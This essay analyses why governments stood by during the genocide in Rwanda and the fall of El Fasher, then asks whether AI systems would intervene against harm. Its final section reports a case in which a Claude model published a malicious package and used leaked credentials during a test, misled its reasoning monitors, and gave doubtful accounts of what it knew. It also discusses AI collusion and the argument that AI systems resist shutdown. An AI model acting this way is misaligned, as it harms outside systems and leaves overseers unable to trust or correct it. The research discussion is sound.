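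Some officials doubted that action would work. The British ambassador said so repeatedly in the Security Council, New Zealand's representative had reservations, and Frank Wisner's memo on jamming gave technical reasons to expect little from it. But when the British delegation told the Council that there was "no evidence" that UNAMIR could protect civilians, UNAMIR soldiers were already sheltering thousands, and UN staff had mentioned this to the Council several times.

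American diplomats sometimes gave reasons that had nothing to do with whether protection would work. On 16 April one of them told the Belgian ambassador that it was "unacceptable" to use a humanitarian drama as grounds for keeping the peacekeepers in Rwanda, because such arguments might make other missions unworkable. A former American diplomat recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2019) that in late May senior officials from several departments were discussing what colour to paint the armoured vehicles for the new UN force, which suggests they had not concluded that the vehicles were useless.

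The refusal to reinforce UNAMIR before April is the hardest to explain by doubt that action would have saved lives. When the United States and Britain blocked the one measure that even Kuperman thinks might have averted the genocide, they cited its cost and the danger to the peacekeepers.

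## Why does each government leave it to the others?

A government may decline to take a measure it believes would save thousands of lives because another government might take it instead. If they all reason this way, none acts, although each would rather see the genocide stopped. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game with this structure.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose that n governments could each stop a genocide alone. Each values the rescue at b, whoever carries it out, and would lose c by carrying it out itself, where c is less than b. A government would act if it knew that no other could, but if others could, it would prefer that one of them act instead.

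The best outcome is that exactly one government acts, but they need some way to settle which. If nothing distinguishes them, game theorists look for a rule that all of them could follow without any one of them gaining by breaking it. Under this rule, each government stays out with the same probability, x:

1. A government that acts gets b − c for certain.
2. A government that stays out gets b unless all the others stay out too, which happens with probability x^(n−1). On average it gets b × (1 − x^(n−1)).
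3. If acting were better, all would act, and any one of them could then save c by staying out. If staying out were better, all would stay out, and any one could then gain by acting. The two must therefore be equally good, which means that x^(n−1) = c/b.
4. Each government stays out with probability x = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). All of them stay out with probability x^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If acting costs half of what the rescue is worth to each government (c/b = 0.5), the results are:

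| Governments able to help | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 15 | 5% | 48% |

When more governments could help, each is so much less willing to act that the victims are worse off. The governments don't gain from one another's presence either, since each gets b − c on average, the same as it would get by acting alone.

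In the decision inequality, s is the number of people a government can expect to save by acting itself, and it falls when another government might act instead. If a measure would save 10,000 people and there is an even chance that another government will take it, s is 5,000.

The game also suggests that waiting for others does most harm when governments care only just enough to act. In the earlier example, jamming a radio station brought a government a benefit of 8 units and a burden of 5. If ten governments were in that position, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none of them jammed the station. If they gave foreign lives ten times as much weight, the benefit to each would be 80 units, and the chance that nobody acted would fall to about 5 per cent. Waiting for others is therefore a poor explanation of why governments refuse measures that demand very little of them, unless they hardly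 cared about the victims in the first place.

### Do larger groups help less?

Experiments support only half of Diekmann's prediction. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), people volunteer less often in larger groups, but larger groups do not usually fail more often. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith also found that people volunteered less often in larger groups.

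*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports an experiment in which one person steadily lost money until somebody else paid a fixed sum to stop the loss. People who were the only possible helper mostly paid at once. With one other possible helper they tended to wait several seconds, and with three others they waited longer still. But victims with more possible helpers got help sooner and more often. This is because about 30 per cent of the participants never helped anyone. A lone bystander had a 30 per cent chance of being such a person, while the chance that all four bystanders in a group were was less than 1 per cent.

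Some people prefer to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), between 15 and 36 per cent of participants volunteered at the first possible moment to give up money for an unlucky member of their group, although somebody else might have done it. Participants were less willing to help when it cost more. About a fifth refused to pay $1 even if nobody else could help, and about two-fifths refused to pay $4. Sending an army is expensive, so governments eager to do it are probably rare, and one without aircraft or armoured vehicles may not be able to do much.

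Psychologists had been studying a similar problem since the 1960s. In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and a newspaper reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing, though later research has questioned this account. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the witnesses had failed to act partly because there were so many of them. They put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One of the voices, a recording, then began to choke and beg for help, as if the speaker were having a seizure.

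Among students who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the voice stopped, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed there was one other listener and 31 per cent of those who believed there were four. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less responsible when others could also help. Unlike the volunteer's dilemma, it does not require anyone to calculate. The students who stayed in their rooms seemed still undecided, and they often had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

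The victim's chance of eventually getting help hardly changed, though. If each of five bystanders has a 31 per cent chance of helping, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one will, about the same as for a single bystander. The larger group mainly delayed help. Darley and Latané calculated that a victim had about an even chance of getting help within 45 seconds with one bystander, and no chance with five. These figures are rough because only 13 students took part in each condition. Delay is especially harmful in a genocide as fast as Rwanda's.

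Evidence from real emergencies is more hopeful. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in *Would I be Helped?*. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of the conflicts. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and almost four of them helped. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would help. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites an earlier review of many experiments, which found that the presence of others does not discourage people from helping in violent or dangerous emergencies and may encourage them.

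### Are governments like people in the street?

These findings apply only partly to governments. Philpot and colleagues counted a calming gesture or a touch on the arm as an intervention, and their footage included mild arguments as well as serious violence. By that standard, most governments intervened in Rwanda, since most at least appealed for calm. A bystander can also step between two drunk men without help, but hardly any government can stop an army alone. According to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of research that uses camera footage, bystanders calm a fight more successfully when there are more of them and they coordinate.

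Governments also have advantages over the students in the experiment. Darley and Latané prevented the students from finding out what the others were doing. A foreign ministry has weeks to decide, a staff to advise it and diplomats who can ask other governments about their plans. It is hard to believe that a cabinet stays undecided for three months for the same reasons that the frightened students hesitated.

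The idea that groups spread blame may apply better to governments. Darley and Latané suggested that blame spreads across a group along with responsibility, so each member has less to fear from doing nothing. The inquiry into Rwanda for the United Nations (1999) held several actors responsible, including the Secretary-General and his staff. Voters and historians are unlikely to single out a minister whose government stands by along with more than 180 others. Belgium's request for "cover" makes sense as an attempt to share the blame for leaving. Sharing blame should not work in law, because each state has its own duty to prevent genocide.

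### Who should go first?

Governments differ in strength, which should make it easier to settle who acts. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann 1993) changes the game so that one player loses less by helping than the others do. The same kind of calculation as before then makes the strongest player the most likely to stay out, which is absurd. It implies that if three people saw someone drowning and only one of them could swim, the other two would be more likely to jump in.

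Students at the University of Mannheim behaved more sensibly. Some could help by giving up 20 points, while their partner would have had to give up 80. Only 16 per cent of the students with the smaller sacrifice stayed out, compared with 93 per cent of their partners. But in groups of five, the strongest player had to give up 40 points to help and the others 50. In those groups, 70 per cent of the strong players stayed out, compared with only 44 per cent of the weak ones. The strong player's advantage was apparently too small to make them the obvious volunteer.

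A government can become the obvious one to act for several reasons. In 1971, refugees from East Pakistan were crossing into India, which could not expect a distant country to take them in and eventually went to war. In 1999, militias in East Timor killed more than a thousand people after a vote for independence from Indonesia, and Australia, a neighbour with a capable army, agreed to lead a force. Its first soldiers landed five days after the Security Council authorised the mission. They did not have to fight their way in, because Indonesia had consented under heavy pressure, but it was also clear which country was in charge.

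Belgium, Rwanda's colonial ruler until 1962, supplied the best soldiers in UNAMIR. Relying on one such country is risky because the others have little reason to prepare. In the Mannheim experiment, nearly all the weak players stayed out when their partner was strong, so if the strong player had stayed out too, usually nobody would have helped. When Belgium pulled out in April 1994, no other country had a well-equipped battalion ready to replace it.

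### The force that nobody filled

Governments can talk and agree on who will go first, but in 1994 they often used their talks to ask someone else to do it. On 20 April Ibrahim Gambari, Nigeria's ambassador to the UN, asked Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali to resist a withdrawal from Rwanda. According to the inquiry (United Nations 1999), Boutros-Ghali said he felt as though he was "fighting alone" and urged Gambari to have African leaders write letters. The next day the Council voted unanimously to cut the force. Nigeria voted in favour, although it had proposed strengthening the force eight days earlier.

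In early May, Boutros-Ghali was looking for African countries that would act, but they first wanted to know how large the force would be, what it would cost and who would supply it. Nigeria, which held the Council's presidency that month, complained of a "chicken and egg" situation.

On 17 May the Council authorised 5,500 troops. Boutros-Ghali had proposed to deploy them within about a month, according to the United Nations' *Historical Background* on the mission. One battalion would secure Kigali airport and other sites in the first week, two more would arrive over the next two weeks, and the rest would follow. He wrote to African heads of state the day after the vote, and his envoy toured the region to ask for soldiers. But UNAMIR grew only from 444 people in Rwanda in early May to 503 on 19 June. By 25 July, after the genocide had ended, it had 550, a tenth of the authorised number.

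Ghana was willing to send soldiers immediately, but they had no armoured vehicles and had to wait for other countries to supply some. The United States had vehicles but took weeks to send any. In the volunteer's dilemma, a government holds back because it hopes others will act. That model assumes that one volunteer is enough, so it does not describe this problem well. If a force needs five contributors and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of delivering, the chance that all five deliver is only 33 per cent. A government may then hold back because it expects others to fail.

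Governments may have failed to provide soldiers for the force because each was waiting for the others. The Council's members had voted for it and then mostly left others to supply it, as one would expect if they were waiting. But voting took little effort, and some members may only have wanted to look as if they were acting. On 31 May Boutros-Ghali reported that the international community appeared "paralysed", and on 19 June he told the Council how few soldiers he had. After that, no member could reasonably believe that others were providing the soldiers needed. France began its own operation on 23 June, the day after the Council authorised it. Other governments may have taken this as a new reason to wait, but most had also done nothing in the weeks before.

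Waiting for others to rescue the Tutsi is an even worse explanation for how the United States and Belgium acted in April. A government that hopes others will act should welcome any country that offers to. But Belgium campaigned for every contingent to leave, and Power found that the United States worked to block reinforcements from other countries.

### The veto as obstacle and excuse

A government willing to intervene may also need the Security Council's permission. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes to pass, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. One unwilling member can therefore prevent a rescue that, in the volunteer's dilemma, a single willing government could carry out alone. A government that expects a veto has little reason to prepare its soldiers.

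Permanent members often get their way without casting a veto, and none of them vetoed a resolution on Rwanda in 1994. In May the United States proposed that the new, larger force require the consent of both sides in the war, and that most of the troops wait for further Council decisions. France and New Zealand objected to the delay, and the members bargained for hours. In June China objected to the word "genocide" in another resolution, so the Council settled on "acts of genocide".

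In other cases, permanent members have openly used the veto to block action. In May 2014 thirteen Security Council members voted to refer the crimes committed in Syria to the International Criminal Court, but Russia and China vetoed the referral. Since 2015 more than 100 governments have signed a code of conduct promising not to vote against credible proposals to stop genocide. Britain and France have signed it, but the other three permanent members have not.

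The veto still blocks less than governments sometimes imply. It can prevent the Council from imposing sanctions, sending peacekeepers or authorising force, but each government can still grant asylum, stop its own arms sales, cut off aid or name the killers. NATO even bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's authorisation, although many lawyers consider the bombing illegal.

This makes the veto a convenient excuse. A government can propose a strong resolution that it expects a rival to veto, take credit at home for trying, and never have to send anyone. In the decision inequality, it gets some of the domestic reward (d) without the losses (r and o). When a veto blocks the resolution, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the government would otherwise have acted.

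In May 1994, governments did not send soldiers to Rwanda even after the UN Security Council had authorized them to. Ingvar Carlsson, the former Swedish prime minister who led the inquiry into the UN's response, told the Council in April 2000 that it could have prevented at least some of the tragedy. He called the lack of political will the most dangerous obstacle to its work for peace (United Nations, 2000).

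## What happened at El Fasher, where the warnings were precise?

In April 2023 war broke out in Sudan between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which had seized power together in a 2021 coup. The RSF grew out of the Janjaweed, the militias behind the genocide in the western region of Darfur in the 2000s. By December 2026 estimates of the war's death toll ran into the hundreds of thousands (Ramadan and Choukeir, 2026, *UAE pulls out of Sudan peace group*).

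El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, was the last large city in Darfur that the army held. Many Fur and Zaghawa people who had survived the earlier genocide lived there or in huge camps nearby. The RSF besieged the city for about eighteen months and captured it on 26 October 2025. Foreign governments had much earlier and more exact warnings than before the genocide in Rwanda.

### Two years of warnings

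The Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University tracks atrocities with satellite images and public sources such as social media videos. In June 2026 its director, Nathaniel Raymond, told a British parliamentary committee about the Lab's dealings with the Foreign Office. His statement, *Written Testimony* (Raymond, 2026), draws on his messages, notes and phone records from the time, but it is one side's account.

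In mid-2023 the Lab was working for a US State Department programme and documenting RSF killings of the Masalit, another of Darfur's non-Arab peoples. Its analysts mapped where the RSF had burned villages and saw that the attacks pointed towards El Fasher. They judged that the army's garrison would be unable or unwilling to stop a siege, and that RSF fighters would kill Fur and Zaghawa if they took the city. Seasonal rain kept pickup trucks off the roads, so the RSF could not arrive before the dry season, about four months away. In July 2023 the Lab concluded that an attack on as many as 1.5 million people was likely.

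That month Raymond briefed members of the UN Security Council in private, and British diplomats asked him what could prevent a massacre. He proposed moving a UN rapid-reaction brigade from neighbouring South Sudan, because recruiting new soldiers would take too long. He warned that the brigade would need aircraft, field hospitals and an agreement with Sudan's government, and admitted that the Council would probably not send it. In later briefings he also suggested air patrols to keep the RSF out of a protected zone.

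The Lab correctly predicted the place, the attackers and the victims, but not the date. In November 2023 it judged an assault to be imminent, but the city held out for almost two more years. Officials could reasonably have begun to discount the warnings during that wait. They had less excuse from the spring of 2024, when RSF fighters burned the farming villages that fed El Fasher. On 16 April the Lab reported fires in nine villages and declared that the siege had begun. It published nearly 70 reports during the siege, or about one every nine days.

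According to Raymond, the Lab also privately briefed British officials more than two dozen times. The officials included diplomats at Britain's UN mission, the Foreign Office's atrocity prevention team and senior staff of David Lammy, Foreign Secretary from July 2024 to September 2025. Even without these briefings, the British government knew about the siege. In June 2024 the Security Council adopted a British-drafted resolution that called for de-escalation in El Fasher and asked the Secretary-General for recommendations on protecting civilians.

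### Britain's four options

Britain has been the Security Council's "penholder" on Sudan since 2019, which means that it takes the lead in drafting the Council's resolutions on the country. The best account of what it decided comes from the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), a watchdog that examines British aid. ICAI's *UK aid to Sudan*, published in October 2025, describes an internal Foreign Office paper from October 2024, about six months into the siege. The paper set out four ways to do more for civilians:

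1. Establish an international mechanism to protect them.
2. Fund protection work led by local people.
3. Support efforts to hold perpetrators accountable, and engage with the armed groups.
4. Provide more protection through humanitarian aid.

The Foreign Office chose the fourth option, which ICAI calls the "least ambitious". It gave the International Committee of the Red Cross an extra £10 million for work that included protection, and supported two smaller organisations. Officials told ICAI that they saw the value of locally led protection but that their Sudan team was too overstretched to start a complex new programme. ICAI also mentions political obstacles.

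The team was overstretched partly because of earlier British decisions. The government had cut aid to Sudan from £142.6 million in 2020–21 to £31.1 million in 2022–23, and had closed the embassy's defence section in 2022. After evacuating Khartoum in 2023, it dismissed most of its key Sudanese staff, saying it could not keep them for legal and practical reasons. The government did not make these cuts with El Fasher in mind, but they left fewer people to deal with it.

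In their formal reply, *Independent Commission for Aid Impact's review of UK aid to Sudan* (2025), UK ministers accepted all seven of ICAI's recommendations and conceded that their work on protection could go further. But they denied having chosen the least ambitious approach to preventing atrocities. They pointed out that Britain had led efforts to create the UN fact-finding mission for Sudan and was paying £1.5 million for a project to verify attacks on civilians. Evidence from this work may help to convict perpetrators later, and the prospect of a trial might restrain some commanders. However, ICAI found that these international efforts had not yet changed the perpetrators' behaviour.

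Britain still did more than most governments. It doubled its yearly aid for the crisis in Sudan and the surrounding region to £231.3 million in 2024–25. It spent £145.8 million of that inside Sudan, about as much as before the cuts. In November 2024 Britain and Sierra Leone proposed a Security Council resolution on protecting civilians. Fourteen of the fifteen members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it.

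The veto stopped a real attempt to act, but it does not explain the choice Britain had made the month before. Officials may have expected Russia to block an international protection mechanism, but they did not need a Council vote to fund local groups that warn people of attacks or negotiate safe passage. These groups could not have kept the RSF out of El Fasher, though they might have helped some people leave in time.

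### How much did ties with the Emirates matter?

Amnesty International has documented the United Arab Emirates supplying weapons, armoured vehicles and drones to the RSF, and its head calls the Emirates the RSF's "primary backer" in a statement carried by allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The Emirates deny arming the RSF. Sudan sued them for complicity in genocide in 2025, but the International Court of Justice dismissed the case without examining the evidence, because the Emirates had joined the Genocide Convention on the condition that other states could not take them to the Court under it.

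If Amnesty is right, a government could have tried to weaken the RSF without sending soldiers, by pressing its supplier, the Emirates. For Britain, this would have meant quarrelling with a major investor and security partner. Foreign Office staff told ICAI that their approach to the region had to accommodate commercial relationships, security cooperation and other interests. ICAI concluded that these considerations, along with wider geopolitics, had constrained Britain's political stance. This is good evidence because it comes from officials, but they were describing British diplomacy in general and did not say that the Emirates were the reason for choosing the fourth option.

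Raymond gave a harsher account, according to PressTV's *UK suppressed intel on Sudan genocide to protect UAE ties* (2026). His testimony reportedly suggested that British officials had sidelined intelligence on the atrocities and put relations with the Emirates first. PressTV's summary may be biased, because the Iranian state owns it and is hostile to the Emirates. Raymond is also a better witness to what he told officials than to why they decided as they did.

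The British government has said little publicly about its conversations with the Emirates. In September 2026 a bishop in the House of Lords asked what the government had said to the Emirates about a Human Rights Watch report, which alleged that fighters who later committed atrocities in Sudan had passed through Emirati military bases. In her reply, published in UK Parliament's *Sudan* (2026), Baroness Winterton mentioned "regular conversations" with partners including the Emirates. She also listed British sanctions on people suspected of committing atrocities, supplying mercenaries and weapons, or funding the war through the gold trade. She did not say whether Britain had raised the report. Ministers may have been blunter in private, but that is hard for outsiders to verify.

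Britain could also have stopped selling military equipment to the Emirates, as it partly did with Israel in September 2024. Amjad Farid, an adviser to Sudan's army-led government, complained in October 2026 that Britain was still licensing such exports, according to a Sudanese state news report on allAfrica (2026). Farid speaks for one side in the war, and the army has committed atrocities too. But his complaint is still relevant because suspending licences would have put no British soldier at risk.

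### What Washington did

In January 2025 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, determined that the RSF and allied militias had committed genocide in Sudan. The Treasury imposed sanctions on the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, and on seven companies based in the Emirates. Unlike in 1994, American officials used the word "genocide" early, more than nine months before El Fasher fell, but doing so committed them to very little.

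The United States went on arming the Emirates. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced sales of helicopters and fighter-jet parts worth about $1.4 billion, and in June the Senate voted down an attempt to block them. American diplomats tried to end the war through the "Quad", a group of the United States, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. In September 2025 the four called for a three-month humanitarian truce, but the siege continued.

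Including the Emirates in the Quad made sense because a mediator needs whoever can influence the RSF, but it also made the other members less likely to accuse the Emirates in public. Gavin (2026), an Africa specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *Failure to Act in Sudan (Again)* that the RSF could not keep fighting without money and arms from abroad. She thinks the governments able to penalize the Emirates hold back because they fear losing investments or military bases. She infers these motives from what governments do, so her argument is weaker evidence than the interviews in ICAI's review. Some American politicians do want more pressure. In 2026 senators from both parties introduced the PEACE in Sudan Act, which targets the war's foreign backers.

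### The fall of the city

In April 2025 the RSF overran Zamzam, the largest of the camps near El Fasher, and killed more than 1,000 people, according to a later UN count. Two days after the RSF took the camp, foreign ministers met in London for a conference on Sudan that Britain had helped to organise. They could not agree on a joint declaration, largely because the Arab governments present disagreed with one another.

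The UN estimated that about 260,000 people remained in El Fasher by late summer. The RSF built an earth wall around the city that trapped people trying to flee. In early October Britain brought forward a £10 million payment to an aid fund because conditions in North Darfur were getting worse, according to ICAI's *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review* (2026). The army's defence collapsed later that month. RSF fighters then killed, raped and detained people on a huge scale, and filmed themselves doing it.

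Estimates of the dead differ by a factor of ten:

| Source | Estimate | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN human rights office | At least 6,000 | First days after the city fell | A minimum for those days |
| Humanitarian Research Lab | As many as 60,000 | October and November 2025 | Reports from the ground, UN and press figures, and more than 150 clusters of what appear to be bodies in satellite images |

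Both figures may be correct, because the UN's is a minimum for a few days and the Lab's is an estimate for about five weeks. The higher figure is much less certain, since nobody can count the bodies in a pile from satellite images. Even the lower figure is close to the number killed at Srebrenica. Neither figure includes people who starved during the siege. Raymond thinks a full count will probably be impossible because the RSF spent months burning and burying the dead.

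In February 2026 the UN fact-finding mission concluded that the killings bore the "hallmarks of genocide". A court could still disagree about intent, but the victims were largely the same peoples that the Lab had named in July 2023. A year after the city fell, a resident who had gone back told Human Rights Watch (2026) that the city looked as if a tsunami had hit it. Amnesty International USA's *Sudan* (2026) reports that the people still there faced detention and torture and received little aid.

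### Did governments behave differently over El Obeid?

By June 2026 the RSF was gathering forces around El Obeid, a city of about half a million people in central Sudan. The UN human rights chief warned of a catastrophe, and the US State Department expressed "deep concern". A spokesman for the UN Secretary-General said the horrors of El Fasher must not be repeated in El Obeid (Arab News, *Fears grow for civilians as paramilitary group closes in*, 2026). In July Nazhat Khan, the deputy prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, told the Security Council, "We cannot say we did not know" (Arab News, *Why fears are growing that Sudan’s El-Obeid could become the next El-Fasher*, 2026).

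Britain was better prepared by then. In February it had launched the Coalition for Atrocity Prevention and Justice in Sudan, which had seven members by July. The coalition had issued two joint statements, one condemning an attack on a hospital and the other warning of atrocities in the city of Dilling. The government had also sent more than 15 additional staff to its Sudan teams and protected £146 million of aid for the year. In a follow-up, ICAI found that the Foreign Office was now pursuing more of the options from its 2024 paper, including local protection work. In April 2027, ICAI will assess what difference this has made.

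Britain also called for an urgent debate on El Obeid at the UN Human Rights Council in July, which led to an investigation by the fact-finding mission. Kirsty McNeill, a Foreign Office minister, listed this among the government's steps in a parliamentary answer (UK Parliament, 2026). In the autumn Britain was supporting American efforts to renew the UN arms embargo on Darfur and, if possible, widen it.

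These steps suggest that the failure at El Fasher changed British behaviour. Most of the changes, though, were in statements, investigations, aid and staff, which are the easiest measures to take. In November 2026 Amnesty was still asking the UN and the African Union to send a force to protect civilians, and the Security Council to extend the arms embargo to the whole of Sudan.

El Obeid had not fallen by mid-November, probably mainly because of the Sudanese army. In late July the army recaptured the highway that links the city to Khartoum, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Drone Strikes Rock Sudan’s El-Obeid After Army Secures Highway* (2026). El Fasher had no such open route, because the RSF held almost all the territory around it. Foreign warnings may have made the RSF or its backers more hesitant, but there is no good evidence of this. On 27 July, after weeks of warnings, Dagalo told his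 fighters to consider themselves "unleashed", according to AFP's *Sudan RSF leader 'unleashes' fighters after army gains in Kordofan* (2026).

People in El Obeid are still in danger from both sides. Amnesty investigated nine RSF drone strikes that killed 37 civilians in and around the city between June and August. Some hit the power plant, fuel stations and the main market. The RSF denied responsibility and blamed the army. In October, UN investigators reported that the army's security units had arrested thousands of people, according to Global Issues' *Civilians in Sudan’s El Obeid trapped between drones and incarceration* (2026).

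The peace talks have gone badly. In October the United States brought Britain, Germany, Norway and Qatar into the stalled negotiations, according to Africa Intelligence's *Washington broadens circle of mediators in bid to break deadlock* (2026). On 2 December the Emirates left the Quad. *UAE withdraws from Sudan Quad citing inability to find consensus* (Mostafa, 2026) reports that their foreign ministry cited differences between the members. Sudan's army-led government welcomed their departure. The remaining mediators may now find it harder to influence the RSF, but they have less reason to avoid criticising the Emirates.

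### Which explanations fit?

Lack of information does not explain what happened at El Fasher. The Lab's mistake about the date gave reason to doubt its timing of the attack, but not its warning that the city was in danger. The American government could not plead uncertainty about the killers' aims after January 2025, when it found that they were committing genocide, so its q in the decision inequality must have been close to 1. Britain had made no such finding, but the duty to prevent genocide begins when there is a serious risk of it, and British officials had been discussing that risk for over a year.

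Fear of casualties may explain why no government sent soldiers. Raymond's brigade would have faced a large, well-armed force while far from its own base, even if few of its soldiers had been British or American. But pressing the Emirates or paying local groups to protect their neighbours would have put no British or American soldiers at risk.

It was reasonable to doubt that sending troops would work. In October 2024 the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that the conditions for a successful UN protection force did not exist. Doubt was a weaker reason for rejecting local protection work, since British officials told the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI) that they saw its value. No government tried very hard to put pressure on the Emirates, so it is unknown whether that would have worked. The RSF also earned money from gold and might have found other suppliers.

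Weak demand for action at home fits the case fairly well. There were no marches over El Fasher on the scale of those over Gaza, and Britain did much more after videos of the killings spread around the world. Public attention may have caused that change, but so may ICAI's critical review, published eleven days before the city fell, or the arrival in September of a new Foreign Secretary, Yvette Cooper, who made Sudan a priority.

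Waiting for others probably mattered most in governments' dealings with the Emirates. A government that suspends its arms sales alone loses contracts to competitors and may achieve little, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Britain, which had less influence over the Emirates than the United States did, supported the American-led talks. But waiting cannot explain Britain's choice in October 2024, because the other options in that paper included programmes it could have funded alone.

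Competing interests are the explanation with the most direct support. The evidence comes from what officials told ICAI; inferring those interests from inaction alone would be circular. Trade and security ties help explain why Britain did not confront the Emirates openly, and a shortage of staff time helps explain why it chose the fourth option.

The shortage of staff was a small obstacle by a government's standards. At £150,000 each, 15 more officials would cost £2.25 million a year, about 1 per cent of what Britain was spending on the crisis. If the government would spend £3 million to save one British life, this cost adds 0.75 to the right side of the decision inequality. With q close to 1 and w at 0.001, the officials would have been worth hiring if their work saved more than 750 people. Nobody knows whether it would have, but the government found the staff within months of ministers asking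 for them.

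## Which of these reasons would hold for AI systems?

Overstretched staff were one reason Britain held back over El Fasher. An AI system that can run in thousands of copies would rarely have that problem, but other reasons for standing by may apply to it as much as to a government. This matters because some proposals for AI safety rely on AI systems to stop one another from harming people.

Suppose several companies or governments each run a capable AI system. One system, or its operator, begins to harm humans on a large scale. Another system detects the harm and could hinder it, but would be worse off for doing so. Its own operator might shut it down or retrain it, the harmful system might attack it, or it might have to abandon its current task.

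Like a government, the second system would have measures with different levels of risk. It could warn people, refuse to share data or computing power with the harmful system, or stop passing on its messages. At greater risk, it could try to disable the harmful system by force.

Researchers have mostly tested only parts of this case, usually by giving a model the chance to harm people itself rather than the chance to stop another system from harming them. The evidence is therefore indirect, since a system that would never harm anyone might still fail to intervene.

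### Would rival systems protect humans?

One hope is that developers could set AI systems to watch each other. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, describes "AI checks and balances", in which some systems criticise, supervise and even rewrite others. No single system would have to be safe, as long as the whole arrangement let human interests prevail.

Other writers rely on the AI systems' own interests. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI system that legally owned property would lose by overthrowing the law that protects it. It would also have a reason to object if another system robbed humans, because it might be robbed next. Similarly, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, uses game theory to argue that today's law puts humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other,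 whatever the other does, although both lose from the conflict. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, both sides could gain more from repeated trade than from conflict.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt both arguments. On the book's website, in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they imagine children who govern a city of sociopaths by rewarding anyone who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the treasure for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems that are clever enough to matter to collude in the same way. Against the argument from property, they write in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AI systems could coordinate with each other and leave humans out. They add that a single system might come to dominate, or several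 might build a joint successor.

Their reply has some historical support. When Nazi Germany robbed its Jewish citizens, most other German property owners apparently did not conclude that they would be next. Owners can feel safe when the robbers choose victims by a rule that clearly excludes them, and a rule of robbing only humans would clearly exclude AI systems.

### Seeing the harm but doubting that it is real

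An AI system that reads millions of messages, logs and satellite images might detect a massacre sooner than a foreign ministry would. But developers often test their systems with invented emergencies, which gives a system good reason to doubt that an apparent atrocity is real. Suppose that 99 out of 100 apparent atrocities in its inputs are tests. If it then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely in a real case as in a test, the odds that the atrocity is real rise from 1:99 to 20:99. Its confidence that the atrocity is real (q in the decision inequality) is then only 17 per cent.

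Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models were told that they were doing a hacking exercise and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it kept describing the internet as a simulation.

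Anthropic's researchers later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this about only 1 per cent. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model settled on its plan and added signs that the target was real. The model then mentioned that possibility in 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet made it drop the original plan every time, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of runs.

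This resembles how officials read reports of massacres in Rwanda as news of a civil war, but low q may not fully explain it. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, and later regretted relying so heavily on what the models had written. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether it might be doing real harm, it admitted the possibility 13 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent when they described the question as private. An AI system's claim that it did not know deserves about as much trust as the same claim from a politician.

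The software that Anthropic uses to monitor its models is closer to a bystander than Mythos 5, which was causing the harm. In the company's tests, monitors that read the models' reasoning caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. A bystander that relies on the perpetrator's account can repeat the perpetrator's mistake or accept its excuse.

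The problem may be shrinking. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

The monitors also give some evidence on whether action would work (s). Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. But these monitors run inside the company that operates the model, which gives them access that a rival company's system would not have. If the harmful system is much more capable than the bystander, s could be very low.

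### What could an AI system lose?

A soldier's death is permanent, but if one of a thousand copies of an AI system is destroyed, the operator loses some computing time and whatever that copy had not saved. By this reasoning, the expected loss (r) should be tiny, and the fear of casualties that kept governments from sending troops to Rwanda would hardly exist.

Shutdown and retraining are different because they can affect every copy at once. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued long before today's models existed that almost any goal gives a system a reason to prevent both, because the system can rarely achieve its goal once someone has switched it off or changed that goal (Chin, 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*). Researchers use "self-preservation" to mean behaviour that keeps a system running or unmodified, without implying that the system fears death or wishes to live.

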